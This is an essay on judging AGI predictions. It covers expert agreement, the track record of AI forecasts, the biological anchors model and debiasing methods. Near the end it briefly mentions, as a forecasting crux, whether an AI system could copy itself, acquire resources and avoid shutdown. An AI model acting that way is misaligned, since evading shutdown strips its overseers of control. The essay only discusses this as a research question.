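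Agreement among many experts is impressive only if they reached their views separately. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call AGI dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. A listener starts with a 10% estimate that AGI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If three experts independently call it dangerous, the odds double three times, to 8 to 9, and the estimate rises to 47%. If two of them are only repeating the first, the odds double once, to 2 to 9, and the estimate rises to 18%.

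People who have read one another's work can still add weight to a claim by agreeing with it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a follower who would accept whatever his guru said adds no weight to the guru's opinion. But a colleague who would have noticed a mistake and objected does add some weight, even if she first heard the argument from the guru.

Many of the people who warn about AGI have long known one another. The 2013 discussion that shows Amodei's worry was sincere also shows that it was not independent, because he was debating Yudkowsky and others who shared it. Sceptics influence one another too. Bender wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" with Timnit Gebru, another prominent critic. Warnings from Hinton and Bengio are stronger evidence than warnings from two more members of Amodei's circle would be, because Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers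 building the technology they now fear. But both spoke out in 2023, after seeing the same new systems and probably many of the same arguments. The researchers who answer surveys are more scattered, but one who writes "10%" because Hinton said something similar is not giving an independent opinion.

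## Which errors does the record of AI predictions show?

People's track records are easier to judge than their motives, because anyone can compare a past forecast with what happened. Forecasts whose outcomes are known are also the closest thing to a test of the shortcuts people use when they think about AGI. They show whether people underestimated how fast test scores would rise or how much AI companies would sell. But no event has yet settled what an AGI would want or whether anyone could control it, so the record can't show who is right about those questions.

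Another reason forecasts of AGI's arrival are poor evidence is that, until it arrives, only dates that were too early can be proven wrong. Someone who said in 1965 that AGI would arrive by 1985 was wrong, but nobody can yet judge a forecast of 2060. A list of failed forecasts would therefore make forecasters look too optimistic even if most of them were too pessimistic.

### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

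In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, and AI systems did not begin settling open questions in mathematics by the dozen until 2026. Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field, expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

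Programs of the time could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles, which educated people find hard. Simon and Minsky seem to have made the mistake that Moravec's paradox describes, by assuming that things everyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, would not be much harder for a program.

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI research, made a different mistake by treating the human way of playing chess as the only way to play it well. He was right in 1965 that the field's early successes would not soon lead to general intelligence. But he also argued that strong chess players grasp the whole position at once, and that a program that only calculates moves could not match them. A program from MIT beat Dreyfus in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion largely by calculating.

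*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong and two colleagues, examines five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's critique and the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and finds that experts were generally overconfident. Famous predictions are a biased sample, though, because people remember the ones that went spectacularly wrong. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 63 researchers when to expect human-level machines, and the median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this with six public statements from before 1980, all of which put AGI less than thirty years away. Michie apparently offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so the median is rough, but it suggests that most researchers were less optimistic than the ones people quote.

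### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The paper reported that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, and this finding has held up. It also reported that experts' dates look like everyone else's and that the predictions which have already failed look like the rest, but these two findings have not held up.

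Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or philosophical argument. As a result, Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake, so their paper is not evidence that experts predict AGI no better than other people.

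The predictions did differ when Armstrong grouped them by field instead. Among people who work on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. Among other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The gap may reflect who enters the field more than what they learn there, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. It doesn't show that either group is more accurate.

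The comparison with failed predictions contains a subtler error. Armstrong and Sotala looked at 15 predictions that had already failed, found that they put AGI about as many years away as the others did, and suggested that recent predictions probably shared their faults. AI Impacts rejects this because shorter predictions fail sooner, so failed predictions should be shorter than average even if forecasters' habits never change. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AGI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2015, six of the nine predictions had failed: all three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Ten-year predictions made up half of the failures but only a third of the whole set. If real failed predictions aren't shorter than average, recent forecasters must be predicting differently from earlier ones, so the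 similarity is not evidence that they share the old faults.

The collection is also evidence against a popular theory that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* likewise finds almost no correlation between people's ages and how long they expect to wait for AGI.

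The predictions cluster around twenty years ahead regardless of who counts as an expert. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which is close enough to excite people but far enough away that the prediction won't soon be proved wrong. However, people could reasonably keep answering "twenty years" for decades. If AGI has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, there is always about a 50% chance that it will arrive in the next twenty years. The answer is suspicious only from someone who claims to be following the research, because their estimate should change as the research progresses.

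AI Impacts later cut the list to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, among other changes. The median date stayed at 2030. AI Impacts also found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements did. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that recorded predictions are likely to be early because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and short predictions are more likely to be published. Both are good reasons not to treat collected predictions as the opinion of a field. But 2030 looks more plausible now than it did in 2012, so the public statements may turn out to be more accurate than the surveys.

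### Forecasts of test scores

Benchmarks allow a much fairer test, because forecasts about them can be checked within a year or two and can turn out either too high or too low. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began a contest in which professional forecasters, recruited through the platform Hypermind, predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first year's results. A later survey by the AI Digest asked 421 people for forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed their answers.

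| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | far too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | too low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | close |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | close |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems), 2025 | 62% | 82% | too low |
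| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | far too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | too high |

The MATH result of 50.3% looks like a serious forecasting failure. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was optimistic. He had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the score for 2026. Even for that year, 50.3% was higher than about three-quarters of the outcomes the group considered likely.

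But the size of the error depended on when one result was published. Google's model Minerva achieved the 50.3% score, and its results happened to come out on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The best earlier score was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might have cited the same contest as evidence of hype. The forecasters had failed to see how quickly scores could rise, but the best score on a single date was weak evidence of that.

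On the other benchmarks, progress was a little faster than forecast in understanding video and a little slower in recognising images altered to fool the program. The MATH and MMLU scores both fell far outside the range the forecasters thought likely. If a forecaster's 90% ranges are sound and the questions are independent, at least two of four outcomes will fall outside them only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one surprise about language models could have caused both misses. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might explain the error on MMLU but not the one on MATH.

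The forecasters could have seen from other benchmarks that scores can rise quickly. A commenter on Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on an earlier language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One case doesn't establish a base rate, but it should have made a jump on MATH seem more plausible.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly lower than he expected, and the best MMLU score was slightly higher. The Metaculus crowd did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two systems already published at the time would have scored 74.2%. The forecasters had not kept up with recent results, so this error had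 little to do with intuitions about the distant future.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict long-term risks, held a tournament between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests reading of long passages.

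Some of these errors also came from missing the news. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, whose result came out close to the deadline. The AI experts gave higher estimates, possibly because they had already heard about it.

The organisers also hoped to learn whether forecasters who are more accurate in the short term hold particular views about long-term risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that the tournament had 172 questions, and that the 38 with known outcomes cover bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI. A person could do well on most of those 38 without knowing anything about AGI.

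People who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 expected much faster progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, and many of the questions follow the early part of *AI 2027*. The respondents' forecasts were too low on two of the five benchmarks, almost exact on two and too high on one. A general habit of underestimating exponential growth does not explain this record well, although it may have contributed to the errors of 2021 and 2022.

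Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the overestimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the expected answers might score no more than about 84%, which is below the forecast of 88%.

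### Usefulness and money

The table offers little support for the common belief that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness. In the forecasts for 2025, even people who expected AGI soon underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

Epoch AI considers several explanations, including that the survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. These forecasters reasoned exponentially but assumed too small a growth rate, since revenue grew almost fivefold.

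Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. People usually say that AI forecasts err in the opposite directions.

Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't measure whether AI makes them more productive. Economists predicted that AI would make the experienced programmers in an early 2025 METR study much faster, but it slowed them down. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten, but American hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025. Both predictions overestimated AI's effect on skilled work. They were chosen because they failed, however, so they can't show how common the error is, and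 nobody has scored a large set of forecasts about productivity.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 give some idea of how usefulness differs from ability. In January she named five pairs of tasks, and gave AI an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI systems had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. It was still unclear whether an AI system could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and none was close to organising a wedding for 100. Cotra thinks a wedding would expose AI agents' poor reliability and judgement.

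She estimates that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but that isn't obvious from her forecasts. Her probabilities imply that AI should manage about five of the ten tasks by December, and by August it had clearly managed two and arguably four. She also admits choosing tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Most jobs include less clearly specified work, so progress on her list probably overstates AI's progress at doing those jobs.

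The survey's questions about danger show how easily someone could see a bias that isn't there. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the 30% as an underestimate, and the forecasters' written reasons show that many underrated how much AI could help a non-expert. But the 30% alone is very weak evidence of bias, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. If the three ratings were independent, all of them would rise about 12% of the time even if every probability was right.

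### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of transformative AI that influenced much of the later debate. It is too early to judge the date she predicted, but some of the numbers behind it can now be checked.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the method. Cotra started with an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, and worked out how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power with existing methods. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, assuming that chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and companies' budgets larger. Nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, so she combined several guesses, which she called anchors. One was the computation done by every animal brain in the history of evolution, about 10<sup>45</sup> operations, compared with about 10<sup>23</sup>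 for training GPT-3. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

Keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, although many critics attacked the anchors and the evolutionary one does sound absurd. Using a 2025 review by John Crox, Alexander finds that Cotra was close on companies' spending and on the price of computation. She did not account for companies training models for longer. Her big mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

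Suppose, as a simplification, that AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3 used. If effective computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, reaching that level takes about 22 years. If it grows by a factor of 10.7, it takes less than 12. Correcting only Cotra's estimate for algorithms gives about 13 years. Making the requirement ten times larger adds only one or two years. The forecast therefore went wrong mainly because of its growth rate, which looked ordinary, even though the computation requirement was its strangest part.

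Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study, which found that between 2012 and 2019 the computation needed to match an early image-recognition program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered the figure because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Her reason was sensible, but later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain. Even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low.

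Another explanation, suggested by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure may have made a date in the 2050s seem respectable, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if her estimate for algorithms had been higher. When she later moved her date to 2040, opinion around her was moving the same way, and she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation. Alexander looked into this explanation and came to doubt it, because Cotra had used the only suitable study available and most of her other numbers were about right. The commenter replied that her later revision changed several other parts of the model, so she could have reached an earlier date the first time. Neither can show what she would have done with different data.

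Cotra's model also gave too narrow a range of dates. It put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had objected that it used single numbers for important growth rates. If Cotra had entered a range for the efficiency of algorithms, the model would have given early dates a higher probability, even with the same central guess.

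The evidence does not establish that Cotra's date was wrong, though people usually say it was. The growth rates between 2020 and 2025 are now known, but the amount of computation AGI requires is not. A later version of the model by Tom Davidson, using the corrected growth rates, gives AGI in 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because it matches what people now expect, but that expectation is also a forecast. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, Cotra's original date will look better than the correction.

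### Dates that keep moving

Other forecasters have changed their dates by decades without waiting for an outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave probabilities in 2018 that imply a median of about 2070, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median was around 2050 by early 2020 and 2030 by November of that year. The crowd forecast on Metaculus moved similarly but more slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that it went from putting AGI about fifty years away to about five. In July 2026, the Metaculus question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a more demanding definition.

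The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later than Metaculus forecasters do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The panel's definition partly explains the difference, since it requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

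When forecasts move in the same direction for years, people may be reacting too little to each piece of news. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates, and treats their agreement as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. They are less independent than this implies, because the people who answer surveys, bet on Metaculus and build models all saw GPT-3 and ChatGPT appear. Much of the shift may therefore come from a few shared surprises. Opinion about AI has also moved in the opposite direction, after the disappointments of the 1970s. A forecaster who picks an earlier date only because other people's dates keep getting earlier is extrapolating a trend in opinion, which may not continue even if AI keeps improving.

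## Which methods of correction work?

Forecasters who learn that they underestimated AI last year still have to decide what to change in this year's forecast. Philosophers have proposed ways to examine a judgement, and psychologists have tried to train people to make fewer errors. The psychologists have much better evidence that their methods work, but almost none of it comes from questions about AGI.

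### Taking an argument apart

Writing out an argument's premises guards against accepting its conclusion because the story sounds right. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about opinions on AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Each kind calls for different evidence. Two people who disagree about whether AGI will ruin workers may define AGI differently, or they may disagree about which tasks AI can already do, whether cheaper products create new jobs, or whether losing a job is bad for someone who keeps the income. Better tests of AI would help only with the question about tasks. Listing premises shows people where they disagree, as it did for Carlsmith and the superforecasters, but it doesn't show whose probabilities are right.

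Philosophers also change the irrelevant details of a thought experiment to test whether people were reacting to them. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman on a disease that would kill 600 people. When participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When other participants read that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it. Training in logic may not help. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which philosophers with such training reversed their preferences between similar moral dilemmas just as other academics did.

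The paperclip story is easy to check by changing the machine's goal to, say, making as many doses of vaccine as possible. If a reader finds this version more believable, part of their first reaction was to how silly paperclips are. But people can dispute whether a detail is irrelevant. Most AI researchers would say it makes no difference to the story whether the machine has a body, while Melanie Mitchell, who thinks that human thought depends on the body, might disagree.

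### Would people have the intuition anyway?

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that people would have an intuition whether or not it was true. The philosopher Guy Kahane described its form in 2011. One premise is that a certain cause explains why people hold a belief, and the other is that this cause does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false, so the argument does not commit the genetic fallacy.

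Many people feel that a powerful machine would want to dominate them. If that feeling comes from long experience of ambitious humans, they would have it whatever an AGI wanted, so the feeling isn't evidence of what an AGI would want. Anyone who still expects an AGI to seek power needs another reason, such as Bostrom's argument that power is useful for almost any goal.

One objection is that this reasoning discredits every intuition about AGI equally, because nobody has met an AGI and so no AGI has caused anyone's intuitions. That includes the comfortable feeling that life will go on much as before, which people who have known only ordinary life would have even on the day before AGI arrived. Kahane raised a similar worry that arguments meant to discredit a few moral intuitions by their evolutionary origin may discredit all of them.

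The objection is too strong, because an intuition about something new can come from experience of one of its parts. Someone who has spent twenty years installing software in hospitals may feel that hospitals would be slow to adopt AGI. They would probably feel differently if hospitals changed procedures quickly, so the feeling carries some information. The feeling that an AGI would resent its makers doesn't come from experience of anything similar.

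Like testimony, an intuition is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. If someone has a 90% chance of feeling that a claim is true when it is true, and a 60% chance when it is false, the feeling should raise a 50% estimate to 60%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for intuitions about AGI. Debunking arguments usually rest on a guess about where an intuition came from, and such guesses are easy to make about an opponent.

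### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a method to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

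In the reversal test, someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction has to consider changing it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is better than both more and less. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who think a safe way of raising human intelligence would have bad results. Most of them would also object to lowering it, so they need a reason to believe that people are now about as intelligent as they should be.

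The pace of AI development is a similar case. Suppose Maria opposes a policy that would slow AI progress by a tenth, because it would delay new medicines. She also opposes a subsidy that would speed it up by a tenth, because safety researchers would have less time. She therefore thinks the present pace is about right. But that pace depends on chip supply, investors' mood and competition between companies, and none of these is likely to produce the best pace for humanity.

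Maria can pass the test if she has a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have set some quantities near their best values, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, but no similar process has set the pace of AI. Maria could say that any new policy takes money and effort to introduce. She could also say that the possible losses from changing the pace are larger than the possible gains, but she would have to argue for this, because uncertainty alone could bring good surprises as well as bad ones.

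Bostrom and Ord use a second test to account for the possibility that change itself does harm. They imagine that a poison in the water will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that people take a permanent gene therapy to cancel the effect. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone acts. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. If the higher level is acceptable in that case, it is hard to explain why people should not raise intelligence when there was never any poison.

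In Maria's case, suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and threatens to slow AI progress by a tenth. Engineers restore the old pace with a more efficient chip design, which Maria welcomes. When the factories reopen, progress will be faster than before the earthquake unless governments ban the new design. If Maria would not support a ban, she probably opposed the subsidy because it was a change. If she would, she does prefer the present pace, but she still has to explain why.

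Both tests are less useful for AGI itself. Bostrom and Ord admit that the result is less definite when a change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. *The reversal test*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the method as applying to changes along a continuous dimension, and building AGI at all may not be that kind of change. The method is also meant for judgements about what would be good, so it can't correct a prediction that 2040 will look like today.

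There is little evidence that the reversal test works. The experiments that Bostrom and Ord cite show that people often prefer the status quo, but none of them used the test. Bostrom and Ord infer that a judgement was biased if it changes after the test. But people may change their minds because they can't quickly think of a reason for their original judgement, even if a good one exists.

### Considering the opposite

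In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for people's habit of accepting evidence that supports their views and attacking the rest. They gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students who only tried to be unbiased ended up with more extreme views. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and their views did not become more extreme.

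Someone who cites METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down could ask themselves whether they would have mentioned that the study had only 16 programmers if it had found that AI sped them up. An enthusiast who dismisses the study as too small could ask whether they would also dismiss a favourable study of the same size.

Considering other possible outcomes can backfire if people try to think of too many. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) asked people to think of ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other outcomes were unlikely. A forecaster should therefore look for a few good reasons they might be wrong, and not treat failing to find more as proof that they are right.

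### Forecasting training

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers predicted events such as elections and conflicts. They randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour and taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

The trained forecasters' Brier scores were between 6% and 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, depending on the year. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 55% chance to events that all happen scores about 0.20. To improve that score by 10%, they would have to say 57%. The gain is small, but the training takes only an hour, and it probably caused the gain because forecasters were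 assigned to it at random.

Most questions in the forecasting tournaments had answers within about a year, so the results can't show whether training improves forecasts of AGI decades ahead. A good record on world politics doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI, even in the near term. Superforecasters, whom Tetlock and Mellers identified by their results in these tournaments, later underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. But the training teaches habits that apply to AI, such as writing down a probability and checking it later.

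### Debiasing games and videos

Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce six biases. In each of two experiments, participants either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. The game and the video both explained three biases and suggested remedies, but players also practised and received feedback on how biased their decisions had been. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances, and the bias blind spot (seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers). The second covered anchoring on the first number one hears, assuming that others think as one does, and the representativeness heuristic behind the Linda problem.

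The table shows how much overall bias fell, in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Training | Biases | Straight after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | First three | 1.68 | 1.11 after 8 weeks |
| Video | First three | 0.69 | 0.66 after 8 weeks |
| Game | Second three | 1.74 | 1.16 after 12 weeks |
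| Video | Second three | 1.75 | 1.07 after 12 weeks |

These are large average effects for an hour or less of training, but some results were weaker. Eight weeks after the video, for example, confirmation bias had fallen by only 0.26 standard deviations. The experiments also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from having taken similar tests before. *Serious Efforts at Bias Reduction* reports a separate experiment on the first three biases, in which 30 minutes of the game again worked better than 30 minutes of the video.

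The benefit did extend to some problems the training hadn't covered. The game taught three of the six forms of confirmation bias that Morewedge and colleagues tested. Eight weeks later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the other three, compared with 0.24 on those they had practised. However, the participants knew they were answering questions about judgement, which may have made them more careful.

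Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided that problem in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. At a business school in France, 290 students worked on a case, based on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in which they had to decide whether to enter a motor race. Entering was the worse choice because engines failed in cold weather, which students could discover only by comparing two graphs. Some had already played the detective game, but nobody told them it was related to the case.

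Among the trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the others. The journal abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives this as a 19% reduction, which matches the raw figures, but the accepted manuscript gives 29%. The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had trained more than six weeks earlier.

Timetables, not chance, determined which students trained before the case, and those students scored slightly higher on a test of careful thinking. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked at the 50 students who had trained within a day of the case, before or after, and who were probably more alike. Half of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not. This makes it more likely that the training worked, though the sample was small. In the whole sample, most of the students who had already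 trained still made the wrong choice.

A student who avoids confirmation bias in a motor-racing case after training has applied the training to a new subject. Applying it to AGI forecasts is a much larger step, because the answer can't be found by comparing two graphs, as it can in the racing case. Nobody has tested whether the training helps people forecast AGI.

### Bringing opponents together

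People who can't see their own errors could ask an opponent to point them out. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

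The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, writing forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
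|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

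The sceptics may have had little to do with even the small change in the worried group's estimates. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

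The two groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most valuable cognitive work this century. They disagreed about how long it would then take to become far better than people at everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces some of this disagreement to different starting points, in effect different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought of how the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

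Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate why the change is so small with a hypothetical sceptic at 1% who thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.4% if the sign appeared, still far below that of an opponent at 20%, and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

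For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They collected 75 whose answers would significantly change participants' views about AI risk. Such questions are useful even if they leave most of a disagreement unresolved, because people know in advance what would count as evidence. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. Their reactions to the incidents of 2026 would show whether that was true.

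A reader of the project's results claimed that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. This is somewhat convincing, but those records mostly come from questions that closed within a year or so. The sceptics' argument that the world changes slowly also failed to persuade the other side.

Such persistent disagreement is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The institute had also picked people because they disagreed strongly, which made agreement less likely. With only 22 participants and no comparison group, the project can't show what another format would have achieved. It located the disagreement more precisely,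 but it is poor evidence that discussion makes estimates more accurate.

### When correction goes wrong

People who know about biases still tend to think that they have fewer of them than others do. In 2012 Richard West and colleagues found that this bias blind spot was no smaller in people who did well on cognitive tests. The detective game reduced it by 0.89 standard deviations after eight weeks, so feedback on one's own mistakes seems to help. Learning about biases helps less. People who watched the first video were better than the players at recognising biases immediately afterwards, but they had reduced their own biases much less.

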